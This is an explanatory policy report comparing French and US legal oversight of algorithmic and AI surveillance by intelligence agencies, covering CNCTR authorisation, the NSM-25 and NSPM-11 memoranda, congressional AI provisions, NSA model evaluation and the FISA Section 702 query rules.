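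The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the agency must report how many alerts the algorithm has produced and how relevant they were. This requirement addresses false alarms, because an agency whose algorithm flags thousands of innocent people will have to report poor results within two months. Jourda (2026) explained to the French Senate, in *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, that the second authorisation also limits the damage from a malfunction, because the agency cannot automatically open every record that a faulty algorithm has flagged.

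It is less clear whether these algorithms count as AI. Jourda described them as a finite series of instructions based on the agencies' operational experience. Parliament's intelligence committee, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), has been shown the algorithms in use and denied that they are a "black box". The law doesn't exclude machine learning, but an agency would struggle to set out the parameters of a model that had learned its criteria from data, and the CNCTR would struggle to assess them. The rules may therefore work partly because the algorithms are simple.

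### From an experiment on terrorism to organised crime

| Date | Change to the French rules |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Algorithms allowed as an experiment, only against terrorism |
| July 2021 | Made permanent; full web addresses added to the data |
| July 2024 | Temporarily extended to national defence and foreign interference |
| June 2025 | Constitutional Council rejects extension to organised crime and use of web addresses |
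| August 2026 | Web addresses restored with conditions; organised crime added temporarily |
| July 2029 | All purposes except terrorism due to expire |

In a law against drug trafficking, Parliament tried to let the algorithms search for organised crime as well. Levain (2025), in *Contribution extérieure*, wrote on behalf of La Quadrature du Net about the law's many surveillance measures to the Constitutional Council, which decides whether French laws comply with the constitution. On 12 June 2025 the Council struck down the extension, along with the use of full web addresses for the existing purposes, a power from 2021 that it had had no earlier occasion to examine.

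Unlike ordinary connection records, full web addresses can show what someone has read or searched for. The Council objected that the law let an algorithm analyse such information on a huge scale without setting conditions on which addresses it could use. According to the official commentary on the decision, such analysis was not permanently banned. Parliament itself had to set more precise criteria and could not rely solely on the CNCTR to keep the algorithms within bounds. This matters for AI oversight generally, because even a reviewer with excellent access needs a rule to apply.

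Parliament responded in August 2026. An algorithm may now use a web address only when strictly necessary, and only if the address meets one of three conditions: it leads to material related to the threat, it leads to resources that there is serious reason to think are being used for the threat, or it has technical features likely to reveal the threat. Examples include the pages of a terrorist group's website and an address pattern typical of a cyberattack. According to Jourda, the second condition can cover a search-engine request containing telling keywords, so the algorithm may still examine what people look up. The agencies argued that it was technically impossible to separate the revealing parts of an address from the rest.

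The new criteria impose some limits, but the third is nearly circular, because the algorithm's purpose is to find features that reveal a threat. The Council ruled on the 2026 law on 6 August, and the version the president signed ten days later contains these provisions. The Council did not necessarily approve each of them, since it often examines only the articles that members of parliament dispute.

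The list of purposes has grown steadily since the original experiment, although each addition since 2024 has an expiry date. Parliament was due to receive a report on the defence and foreign-interference algorithms before 1 July 2026. The August law repeated that deadline, even though the date had already passed. Another report, which also covers organised crime, is due by January 2029. Parliament's intelligence committee receives versions of the reports that describe the algorithms.

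The agencies have used the power sparingly. By May 2026 they had launched eight algorithms since 2017, and six were still running. Each took about eighteen months to design, and not all had produced the hoped-for results. Close review is possible with so few algorithms, but the law has not yet been applied to agencies that can produce a new model every week.

French law is stricter than British law because an outside body, the CNCTR, sees the algorithm and its data before and during use, and the agency controls neither the algorithm nor the data. But the law covers only algorithms that scan traffic on telecommunications networks. An agency that uses a language model to search its own files, or data it has bought, does not need this authorisation. The CNCTR's oversight also depends on having enough staff to carry it out. Its chairman told Jourda that the commission was already at the limit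 of its capacity and that more algorithms would add to the strain.

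## What rules govern AI in United States intelligence agencies?

The president sets most of the AI rules for American intelligence agencies and can replace them by signing new ones, as happened on 5 June 2026. Congress has added some duties by statute, mostly about testing and record-keeping. Other laws determine what the agencies may collect. Section 702, for example, lets them gather the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

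### Two sets of rules for government computers

Civilian departments follow memorandum M-25-21, which does not apply to AI in national security systems, the computer systems that support intelligence and military work. The State Department would follow M-25-21 when using a translation model to answer questions about visas, but the NSA would follow the national-security rules when running the same model on intercepted calls.

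The Committee on National Security Systems, an interdepartmental body, sets common standards for these systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the committee can direct the head of an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a system from a known or suspected security threat. For example, if a model on a classified network were leaking files to a foreign server, the committee could order the agency to disconnect it. Because this power covers only security threats, it would not help if a model ran securely but kept flagging innocent people.

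The split also affects what the public can find out. Most departments submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is exempt, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress.

### The framework of 2024

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, and the White House published a companion framework for AI in national security systems. The framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group.

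The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, such as an image of a face. It also barred them from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status or replace the humans involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons. If an agency circulated an intelligence report based solely on AI output, it had to warn readers.

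Some of the prohibitions added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others were real restrictions, such as the framework's ban on agencies guessing a foreigner's religion from his face, a practice that no obvious American statute prohibits.

High-impact uses included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty or their ability to enter the country. For example, an agency might have wanted a model to list everyone who behaved like twenty known couriers, so that it could stop them at the border. Before using the model, the agency would have had to assess the risks and data quality, test the model in realistic conditions, look for unlawful discrimination, and have someone who had not built the model evaluate it. Trained staff would then have had to supervise the model and check regularly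 that it still worked.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system without approval from a court or any other body outside the executive branch. The officer had to explain in writing that following the practice would increase the risks to privacy or safety or unacceptably impede critical operations, and had to report the waiver to superiors.

The framework therefore did well on the first condition of constraint, a rule that covers the conduct, but poorly on the others. The evaluators, the officials who granted waivers and the superiors who were told of those waivers all worked for the executive branch, and nobody could sue over a breach. The framework was in force for less than 20 months, most of them under a president who wanted fewer limits on AI, and there is little public evidence of how far agencies followed it.

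### What replaced it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. It bases its policy on four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff.
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where security or the mission requires it.
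- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No supplier may be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval, a demand that agencies are to write into contracts.
- **Accountability.** Agencies must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and their heads answer for this.

The memorandum's assurance terms mostly concern whether a system does what the agency wants. "Controllability", for example, means being able to monitor and correct a system's operation and results. A model that produced thousands of false alarms would probably fail these sensible requirements. But, like product-safety tests, they don't cover whether an agency should use a working system against particular people.

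The accountability provisions bar agencies from developing or using AI for censorship, building ideological bias into it, or using it for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban takes effect immediately, but what it forbids depends entirely on other law. An agency that wants to guess foreigners' religion from their faces may now do so unless another rule forbids it. The word "unauthorized" may extend the ban to surveillance that breaks an agency's internal rules, though the agency writes many of those rules itself. The ban is still useful because it prevents officials from arguing that the order to adopt AI quickly overrides surveillance law.

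EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections extend to non-citizens who count as "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents. EPIC is right about the law, and the memorandum cannot change it. But an official who reads only the memorandum may take less care with a permanent resident's data. Foreigners abroad may have lost more, because NSM-25 emphasised human rights and its replacement doesn't mention them.

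### Accountability through the chain of command

NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level. Small Wars Journal (2026), a publication on military affairs, takes this to mean that commanders are personally accountable. However, the memorandum sets no penalty for failing to meet the obligations.

One advantage of this approach is that a named official is accountable for the decision to use the courier model, and cannot blame the software if it puts an innocent traveller on a list. A superior can also stop a programme quickly, without waiting for a court.

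But accountability of this kind works best when subordinates break rules that their superiors want them to follow, and badly when the superiors want the surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush himself authorised interception without court orders, so an NSA analyst who reported it up the chain would eventually have been complaining to him.

NSPM-11 also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. This wording is standard in presidential memoranda, and NSM-25 contained it too. A traveller whom the model wrongly flagged could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, if she discovered what had happened and a court would hear the case. But she could not base her claim on the agency's failure to test the model as NSPM-11 requires.

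### The policy due in September

NSPM-11 left the detailed rules for later. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems, including implementation and reporting requirements. They had to consult the heads of the intelligence agencies concerned.

The policy could restore much of what the 2024 framework required. It is supposed to match the rules for civilian systems as closely as possible, including M-25-21's requirements for testing and human oversight. But that instruction applies only "to the extent appropriate", so the drafters could leave out any requirement that the agencies resisted.

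No such policy appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may still exist, since NSPM-11 does not require it to be published. A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due the same day, and the public would not expect to see it. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed AI guidance on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. But according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, it covers using AI to develop software, which is a different subject.

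If there is no new policy, it is unclear which detailed rules apply. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to update their own policies after the new guidance appears, which suggests that internal policies from the Biden years remain in force until then. But the memorandum has already rescinded the guidance those policies were based on. Agencies can therefore keep testing and documenting their models as before, or cite the order to eliminate unnecessary barriers if they want to move faster.

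### Did the president remove the guardrails?

EPIC says NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights but gives agencies little information on how to protect them. It also says most of the text works against protecting those rights.

The administration argues that the old rules slowed the agencies down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 says that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Delay is plausible, because impact assessments and independent evaluations take time and staff. But the fact sheet gives no example of a useful tool that the framework delayed, and the framework allowed waivers for critical operations.

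Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees NSPM-11 as part of a move towards more caution compared with President Trump's earlier orders, which aimed to remove restrictions on AI. He cites the memorandum's testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance. The comparison is fair, but Biden's framework had already required testing for high-impact uses.

Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, both approve of parts of the memo in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology in Biden's Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change". Experts from both parties have long argued that humans must remain responsible for military AI, and both presidents' memoranda adopt that principle. Horowitz has doubts about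 implementation because he thinks this White House has behaved as though executive power had no limits.

Horowitz is right about the principles, but much of the protection in the 2024 rules came from details such as the list of prohibited uses and the requirement that someone outside the project evaluate a model. Based on the published text, EPIC's reading is therefore more accurate for intelligence agencies. Horowitz could still turn out to be right if the governance policy is strong. The lost safeguards were also internal, and an agency could partly waive them for itself.

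Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He is concerned about who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance: the company that makes the model, the executive, the courts or Congress. He argues that the executive should not decide this alone, and that Congress should write the ban into law, along with the testing and accountability rules, and fund independent evaluation.

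A new president could not revoke a statute the way Trump revoked NSM-25. But a statute that only copied the ban on unlawful surveillance would prohibit nothing new, so Congress would have to name the uses it wanted to forbid, as the 2024 framework did.

### How well do agencies follow their own guidance?

The closest public evidence comes from the Pentagon, which issued a memo in 2021 with six principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office asked ten officials about ten AI projects, including some for identifying targets and processing surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results.

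Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. However, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles were not binding and described them as "a memo."

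In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teams apply the principles. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify the responsibilities of its oversight office, but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

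The review examined only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and it did not cover intelligence agencies as such. Still, its findings are a warning about NSPM-11, which also relies on officials to apply general principles. Pentagon officials seem to have fallen short less because they defied the principles than because they lacked expert help and did not know what would happen after deployment. The public learned about these problems because an auditor from outside the Pentagon was able to ask about the projects.

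### What Congress requires

The most direct statutory rules on intelligence agencies' AI are in Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law in December 2025. The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed further rules in August 2026, in its bill for the following fiscal year. The table lists the main provisions on the agencies' own use of AI.

| Provision | What it requires | Who must receive a report |
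|---|---|---|
| 2026 Act, section 6602 | Each agency head tracks and evaluates the agency's AI, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness | Nobody named |
| 2026 Act, section 6603 | Common standards for testing models in proportion to risk; existing AI policies extend to public models on classified networks | Nobody named |
| 2027 bill, section 702 | A review of AI tools used in lethal targeting, and policies to reduce the risks | Congressional intelligence committees |
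| 2027 bill, section 703 | Guidance on AI agents; a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence | Nobody named in the committee's summary |
| 2027 bill, section 705 | Recurring reports on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them | Congressional intelligence committees |
| 2027 bill, section 711 | A ban on models found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without consent | Nobody named in the committee's summary |

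Section 6602 covers AI that an agency buys as well as AI that it builds. It requires tracking, so one check at the time of purchase is not enough. The head of an agency that used the courier model would have to evaluate whether it was accurate, fair and lawful. The section also gives each agency a chief AI officer, putting in statute a post that NSM-25 had relied on.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, negotiated with its House counterpart, lists the minimum that such tracking should include. An agency should record where a model's training data came from if that information is readily available. It should test the model in real-world conditions, monitor purchased systems where appropriate, and set conditions for retraining or retiring a model. The committees also want agencies to avoid, as far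 as practicable, publicly available models that contain data about Americans that the supplier obtained unlawfully.

These are good rules, but the committees expressed them as their view, whereas elsewhere in the same statement they "direct" agencies to act. An agency that recorded nothing about its training data would go against the committees' view but would not clearly break the law.

Section 6603 matters because agencies increasingly use the same models as the public. Without it, an agency might argue that its AI policies covered only systems made for intelligence work. The section requires common benchmarks for tasks such as machine translation and recognising objects in images, and standards for a secure place to test models before buying them. The chief AI officer of the intelligence community, or another officer chosen by the Director of National Intelligence, sets the standards for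 all the agencies. That officer works for the same director the agencies answer to.

Neither section names anyone outside the agencies to check compliance or sets a penalty. The agencies' inspectors general can investigate. A general law also requires agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, so a committee that knows what to ask for can demand the evaluations.

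Other provisions of the same Act are more exacting. The FBI must tell congressional leaders and several committee chairs within 15 days when it opens a counter-intelligence investigation of a candidate for federal office, unless the person who would receive the notice is the target. It must also report any material change in the procedures for the terrorist watchlist within 30 days. The watchlist rule does not mention AI, but the FBI would probably have to tell Congress if it began using a model to propose names for the list.

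The explanatory statement also gives an example of what can happen when an agency ignores such a law. The previous year's Act had required the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. They did not, and the intelligence agencies did not respond to repeated inquiries from the committees. The committees expressed concern and ordered the two officials to create the group within 30 days of the new Act. Congress could have penalised them by cutting a budget, but it is unlikely to do that over a working group, and perhaps equally unlikely to do it over a missing model evaluation.

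### The bill for 2027

Section 705 of the new bill would do the most to inform people outside the agencies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence would have to describe any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before agencies deployed it. The committees could then object while plans were still easy to change.

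What agencies had to report would depend largely on the meaning of "novel". An agency might report its first use of a language model to search intercepted messages, but not later searches or the addition of a new database, even one containing far more data about Americans. The committees could ask questions, restrict money in next year's bill, or complain in public if the information was not classified, but they could not veto a use.

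The bill's guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, addresses a more recent problem. An agent that works for many analysts could combine files that one analyst has permission to see with files that the same analyst does not. The bill would have officials examine whether access controls are adequate for agents. That could prevent an unintended breach, and it would help inspectors find out which files an agent had opened.

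Section 711, the bill's clearest ban on AI models, would require agencies to remove models that had generated abusive sexual images, unless the agency could add safeguards or the supplier fixed the fault. The ban has little to do with surveillance. Officials can apply it easily because it depends on what the model has done, and they need not weigh an operation's value against its intrusion.

A provision that does not mention AI may limit surveillance more. Section 506 would prohibit the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security from collecting information on US persons. This would constrain AI without defining it, because a model cannot profile people from data that the office does not have. But the prohibition would apply only to that office, not to the NSA or the FBI.

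### The NSA as evaluator

Intelligence agencies also help the government assess AI that others develop. An executive order of 2 June 2026 authorises the NSA to decide which AI systems are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", as Klare explains. Under the order, developers can also voluntarily submit those models for government review before release, so that they can fix any flaws first.

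NSPM-11 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint exercises that attack a model to find its weaknesses. The 2026 Act requires the NSA's director to publish guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft. Under the 2027 bill, the center would share threat intelligence with leading developers in a three-year pilot and give researchers a place to test models before release.

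Under Biden, the government arranged voluntary tests of the most advanced models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. Nguyen describes the new approach as bringing testing in-house. The NSA is well placed to do this because it knows how foreign spies break into computers and can use classified information that a civilian tester may not have. A company that wants to know whether a hostile government could misuse or steal its model therefore has good reason to ask the NSA. Submission is also voluntary, so the agency lacks the powers of a licensing authority.

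The NSA's own interests in the models create a difficulty. It is a customer, and the president has ordered it to get the newest models to its staff without delay. A severe evaluation could hold up a product its analysts want. The NSA also spies on foreign computers, so a flaw in a widely used model could be valuable to it as long as the developer doesn't know about the flaw.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. The 2027 bill would have the NSA's director evaluate whether that process deals adequately with flaws in AI, and report to Congress. The director knows the subject, but the process can require the NSA to disclose flaws that are useful to it.

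The same overlap exists for the agencies' own systems. NSPM-11 required the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit, by 3 October 2026, standard methods for testing national-security AI. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director were to review the methods before any publication. Both reviewers are outside the NSA, but they work for the president who ordered the agencies to adopt AI quickly.

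The NSA's tests can help developers and other agencies by finding that a model leaks data or gives wrong translations. But reviewing a company's model before release does not check how the NSA later uses it, including whether a search of intercepted messages was lawful. The arrangement may also weaken one outside check, because a developer that relies on the NSA for warnings about foreign hackers has a reason not to complain about how the agency uses its product.

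## What happened when a court supervised automated searches of intercepted messages?

The president's AI rules leave American intelligence agencies largely to supervise themselves. However, a court has had binding powers since 2008 over how they handle one large store of intercepted messages. The agencies gather these messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, approves the rules for collecting and searching them.

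Section 702 is a good test of what binding court supervision achieves when software does part of the searching. The court has made agencies rewrite their rules and has objected to search tools that bypassed those rules. But the FBI used one such tool for months or longer before the court learned of it, and the court's latest ruling is still secret.

### From certification to search

Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists four: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The certification comes with rules on targeting, retention and querying. An agency may target only foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad and expects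 to have or communicate foreign intelligence. It must limit what it keeps and passes on about Americans, for instance by writing "a U.S. person" in a report instead of a name.

The court has eleven federal judges, chosen by the chief justice. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government, though it can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy. The judges check whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. They don't approve individual targets, who numbered an estimated 349,823 in 2025.

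Once the court has approved the rules, the NSA and the FBI choose selectors, such as a target's email address, and American companies must hand over the target's messages, so an American who writes to a target ends up in the database. An analyst may search for that American by name without a warrant, but only with a specific factual reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. Officials call this a "U.S. person query", and critics call it a backdoor search.

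The Justice Department reviews every NSA targeting decision and must audit every FBI query about a US person within 180 days. It reports the breaches it finds to the court and to Congress. The court can order an agency to delete data and can restrict or end the programme.

In February 2025 the judges refused the first application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking. FISA allows agencies to use information about Americans only if it is necessary for foreign intelligence purposes, and the court wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to include this limit explicitly. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them seven weeks later. Prior authorisation worked as intended here, because the agencies had to fix the rules before they could collect anything under them. But the court is better placed to find faults in written rules than in software, and it usually learns about software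 faults only when the Justice Department does.

### How far did FBI searches fall?

The FBI has misused Section 702 data on a large scale. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a critical briefing, lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

From 2021 the FBI tightened its own procedures, including by requiring agents to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which its systems had previously included by default. In April 2024 Congress wrote most of these changes into law. An agent must now record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before each US person query. The FBI may no longer search the data solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet its disclosure duties in court cases.

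The table shows how many different search terms linked to US persons the FBI used to search Section 702 data. The first figure comes from the intelligence director's report for 2022.

| Period | Search terms | Relevant events |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to November 2021 | About 2.96 million | FBI begins tightening its procedures |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | 119,383 | New procedures in use |
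| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 | Further FBI controls |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 | New statute; some searches uncounted |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 7,413 | One uncounted search tool shut down |

The FBI counts an email address once even if ten agents search for it, and it can count one person ten times if that person has ten addresses. When agents run a batch of searches, the FBI counts every term as a US person query if even one concerns a US person. The figures can therefore overstate or understate the number of people involved.

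A change in how the FBI counts explains little of the overall fall. In its figures for 2022, the FBI began removing duplicates, which reduced the 2021 total from about 3.4 million to 2.96 million. Under the old method, the number would still have fallen by about 94 per cent in a year, to roughly 204,000. More of the fall came from a one-off event in 2021, when the FBI searched for about 1.9 million terms connected with possible victims of foreign hackers. Without those terms, the fall would still have been around 86 per cent.

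The counting method has not changed since then, so it cannot explain the drop from 119,383 to 5,518. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes the lower numbers largely to technical controls, policy and individual caution. This is plausible, because agents could search intercepted messages unintentionally under the old default, and having to write down a reason discourages searches. *How To Deter FBI Surveillance Crime*, a Forever Wars newsletter article, found support for this explanation in an April 2022 FISA Court order, which suggested that fear of getting caught prevented many searches.

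The latest increase, from 5,518 to 7,413, is about a third, although the intelligence director's office calls it slight. The FBI gave Congress the figures in a letter that did not explain the rise, according to The Record. In the same letter, the FBI reported that 38 per cent of queries returned any Section 702 data in 2024 and 28 per cent did in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). If these shares apply to the published totals, about 2,100 queries returned data in each year, and the whole increase was in queries that returned none.

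Part of the increase may be routine. Searches to meet disclosure duties in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081, which would explain about half of the increase if the total includes them. More worryingly, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee and a long-standing critic of the programme, told colleagues that searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. He said the FBI had refused to explain why.

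### The searches that nobody counted

The figure of 5,518 is also too low. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that FBI agents had a tool called the Advanced Filter Function, which let them pick a case file or an account from a menu and review the messages of people in contact with that target. The FBI had treated this as sorting the results of an earlier search. The Justice Department concluded that picking a person from the list was itself a query of raw data, and the FBI shut the tool down in early 2025.

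Suppose an agent searches for a foreign arms dealer's email address and gets 8,000 messages. She then clicks on the name of an accountant in Ohio, and the screen shows the 40 messages the accountant exchanged with the dealer. She would have seen the same messages if she had typed in both names. If the FBI had classed the click as a query rather than a filter, she would have needed a written reason and approval, the Justice Department would have audited the query, and the accountant would have appeared in the annual figures.

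Whether a search is classified as a query thus determines both whether the rule applies and whether anyone outside the FBI can see that it was broken. A falling number of queries may mean that agents search less, or that they search in ways that aren't counted as queries. Nobody can correct the 2024 figure, because the FBI did not keep the records. The Brennan Center for Justice adds that the FBI's reported improvement in compliance also leaves out the filtered searches, since nobody audited them.

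The public knows about this tool because the court described it in a March 2025 opinion, which the government released that September. The Justice Department found the problem and the FBI removed the tool, so supervision did eventually work. But it did not prevent the searches, and no one can now check whether they were justified.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

A year later the FISA Court renewed its approval of the programme but again objected to filtering tools. The government has not published the court's opinion, so the source of each claim about it matters.

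Senators have confirmed on the record that the opinion exists, when the court issued it and that it is critical. Wyden wrote that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and gave other senators the details in a classified letter. He wants to change the programme, which gives him a reason to stress the worst parts. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, had both wanted to renew the programme, but they also asked the government to release the opinion by 15 May, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, published by Wyden's office.

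Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* quotes unclassified government talking points that its reporters obtained. According to them, the court thought the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and the government had until 16 April to appeal or correct them. The talking points do not name the capabilities.

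The more specific account comes from unnamed sources. One told Nextgov/FCW that the judge was concerned about tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to filter raw data. The *New York Times* had reported on 9 April that agencies must redesign these tools. According to the newspaper, the judge held that narrowing the results of a search on a foreign target to one American's messages makes that search a US person query. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this independently, but it is credible because it matches what the Justice Department had concluded about the FBI's earlier tool.

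The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says that the FBI replaced its old filter with a similar one, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA use such tools too. If so, the published figures for 2025 are also incomplete, and the Justice Department, which audits the searches, had accepted the practice that the court later rejected. That would be a more serious failure than in 2024, when the department found the problem.

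The law required the government to complete a declassification review of the opinion within 180 days, by 13 September 2026. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed the deadline. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to a *WIRED* report summarised in VPNLab's *Senators* (2026). On 24 November, EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. The court's approval was still unpublished in early December, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

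Public documents also don't show whether the agencies have complied, whether the government appealed, or how it changed the tools. The judge could have refused to renew the programme but approved another year of collection. That is understandable if the fault was in the search tools and not in the collection. Still, a court will rarely halt one of the country's main sources of intelligence over a faulty search tool, so its practical power is to make agencies redesign their tools.

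### Is it a query when a language model reads the database?

The filters caused this problem without AI, but a language model makes it harder to say where a search begins. The law defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve messages, or data about them, from the Section 702 collection. But a model can process every message in the database before anyone enters a term.

In 2023 the NSA changed its rules so that "processing" no longer counts as a query, and the FISA Court approved the change. Processing includes any step a machine takes to identify, label or organise raw data. A step no longer counts as processing if the machine shows the information to a person, or uses it for intelligence or investigation without anyone looking at it. The court also accepted an NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from larger ones and, in 2024, a CIA system that mines data as it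 arrives. It accepted both because analysts still have to submit a proper query to see anything.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that these systems probably resemble a modern search engine with a language model. This comparison is an informed guess, because the published opinions hide the technical details. In such a search engine, the model converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with an analyst's question, and the search engine finds the messages whose numbers are closest, so a search for boat crossings can find a message that never mentions a boat.

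The note proposes human observability as the test. Under this test, nobody's privacy has suffered while information stays inside the machine, and the law can treat the work as processing. Stricter rules should apply once the machine makes information observable to people. The test is broader than asking whether a person has read a message. In an example from the court, an algorithm puts an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement. The person can't board a plane, which is an observable result, so the test treats it as a possible intrusion.

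This test is clear and fits the statute well. It would also cover the FBI's filter, which showed an American's messages to an agent. But the European Court of Human Rights treats even a computer's initial search as an intrusion, though it also requires stronger safeguards once analysts read the results.

The test is less helpful when the model chooses whose messages become observable. Suppose an analyst asks for everyone who seems to be raising money for an armed group, and the model returns three Americans. Her request is a query, so she needs a foreign-intelligence purpose. But because she hasn't entered any American's name or address, it is probably not a US person query, and the special approvals, audits and statistics for those queries may not apply. The three Americans are still as exposed as if she had searched for them by name. The rule would cover this case if it applied to what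 the model returns as well as what the analyst types.

Another difficulty is that the model can draw conclusions about people before an analyst runs a search. It might label a man in Michigan as a likely fundraiser while it organises the data. Under the observability test, this label is harmless until someone sees it, and that is true of the label itself. But the label may later move his messages to the top of an analyst's results, and her written reason for the search won't explain that ranking.

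AI agents can run many searches after a single instruction, but the law requires a fact-based reason before each query. The note concludes that current AI systems probably can't meet this requirement, so a human analyst must start every search. A language model can easily write a plausible reason for a search, but it is harder to determine whether that reason has an adequate factual basis and who is responsible if it doesn't. The FBI's treatment of batches suggests that an agent that looks up 50 Americans has made 50 queries, even if its user gave only one instruction.

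### Does searching for an American need a warrant?

Even if everyone agreed that a search was a query, judges would still disagree about what the Constitution requires. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, was convicted of trying to support terrorists after the government intercepted his emails with foreigners under Section 702. In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, found that collecting the emails was reasonable. But it held that searching the stored messages for an American or another US person such as Hasbajrami is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must be reasonable in its own right. The judges suggested that such a search might need a warrant, comparing it to searching a lawfully seized phone.

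The case went back to a trial judge. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, she decided that the searches had needed a warrant but let the conviction stand because the agents had acted in good faith.

The FISA Court, by contrast, judges the programme as a whole. It has held that the rules on targeting, retention and querying together protect Americans enough without a separate constitutional test for each search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* favours this approach, on the grounds that a phone can reveal almost everything about its owner, whereas Section 702 data contains only what Americans exchanged with foreign targets.

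That argument holds for most Americans, but it is weaker for a journalist who covers the Middle East or someone whose relatives live abroad, because a model can piece together a detailed picture of their lives from years of messages to several targets. The FISA Court's reasoning also depends on the agencies following their rules. If filters allow searches without reasons or records, one of the safeguards the court relied on is missing.

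### The case for the programme

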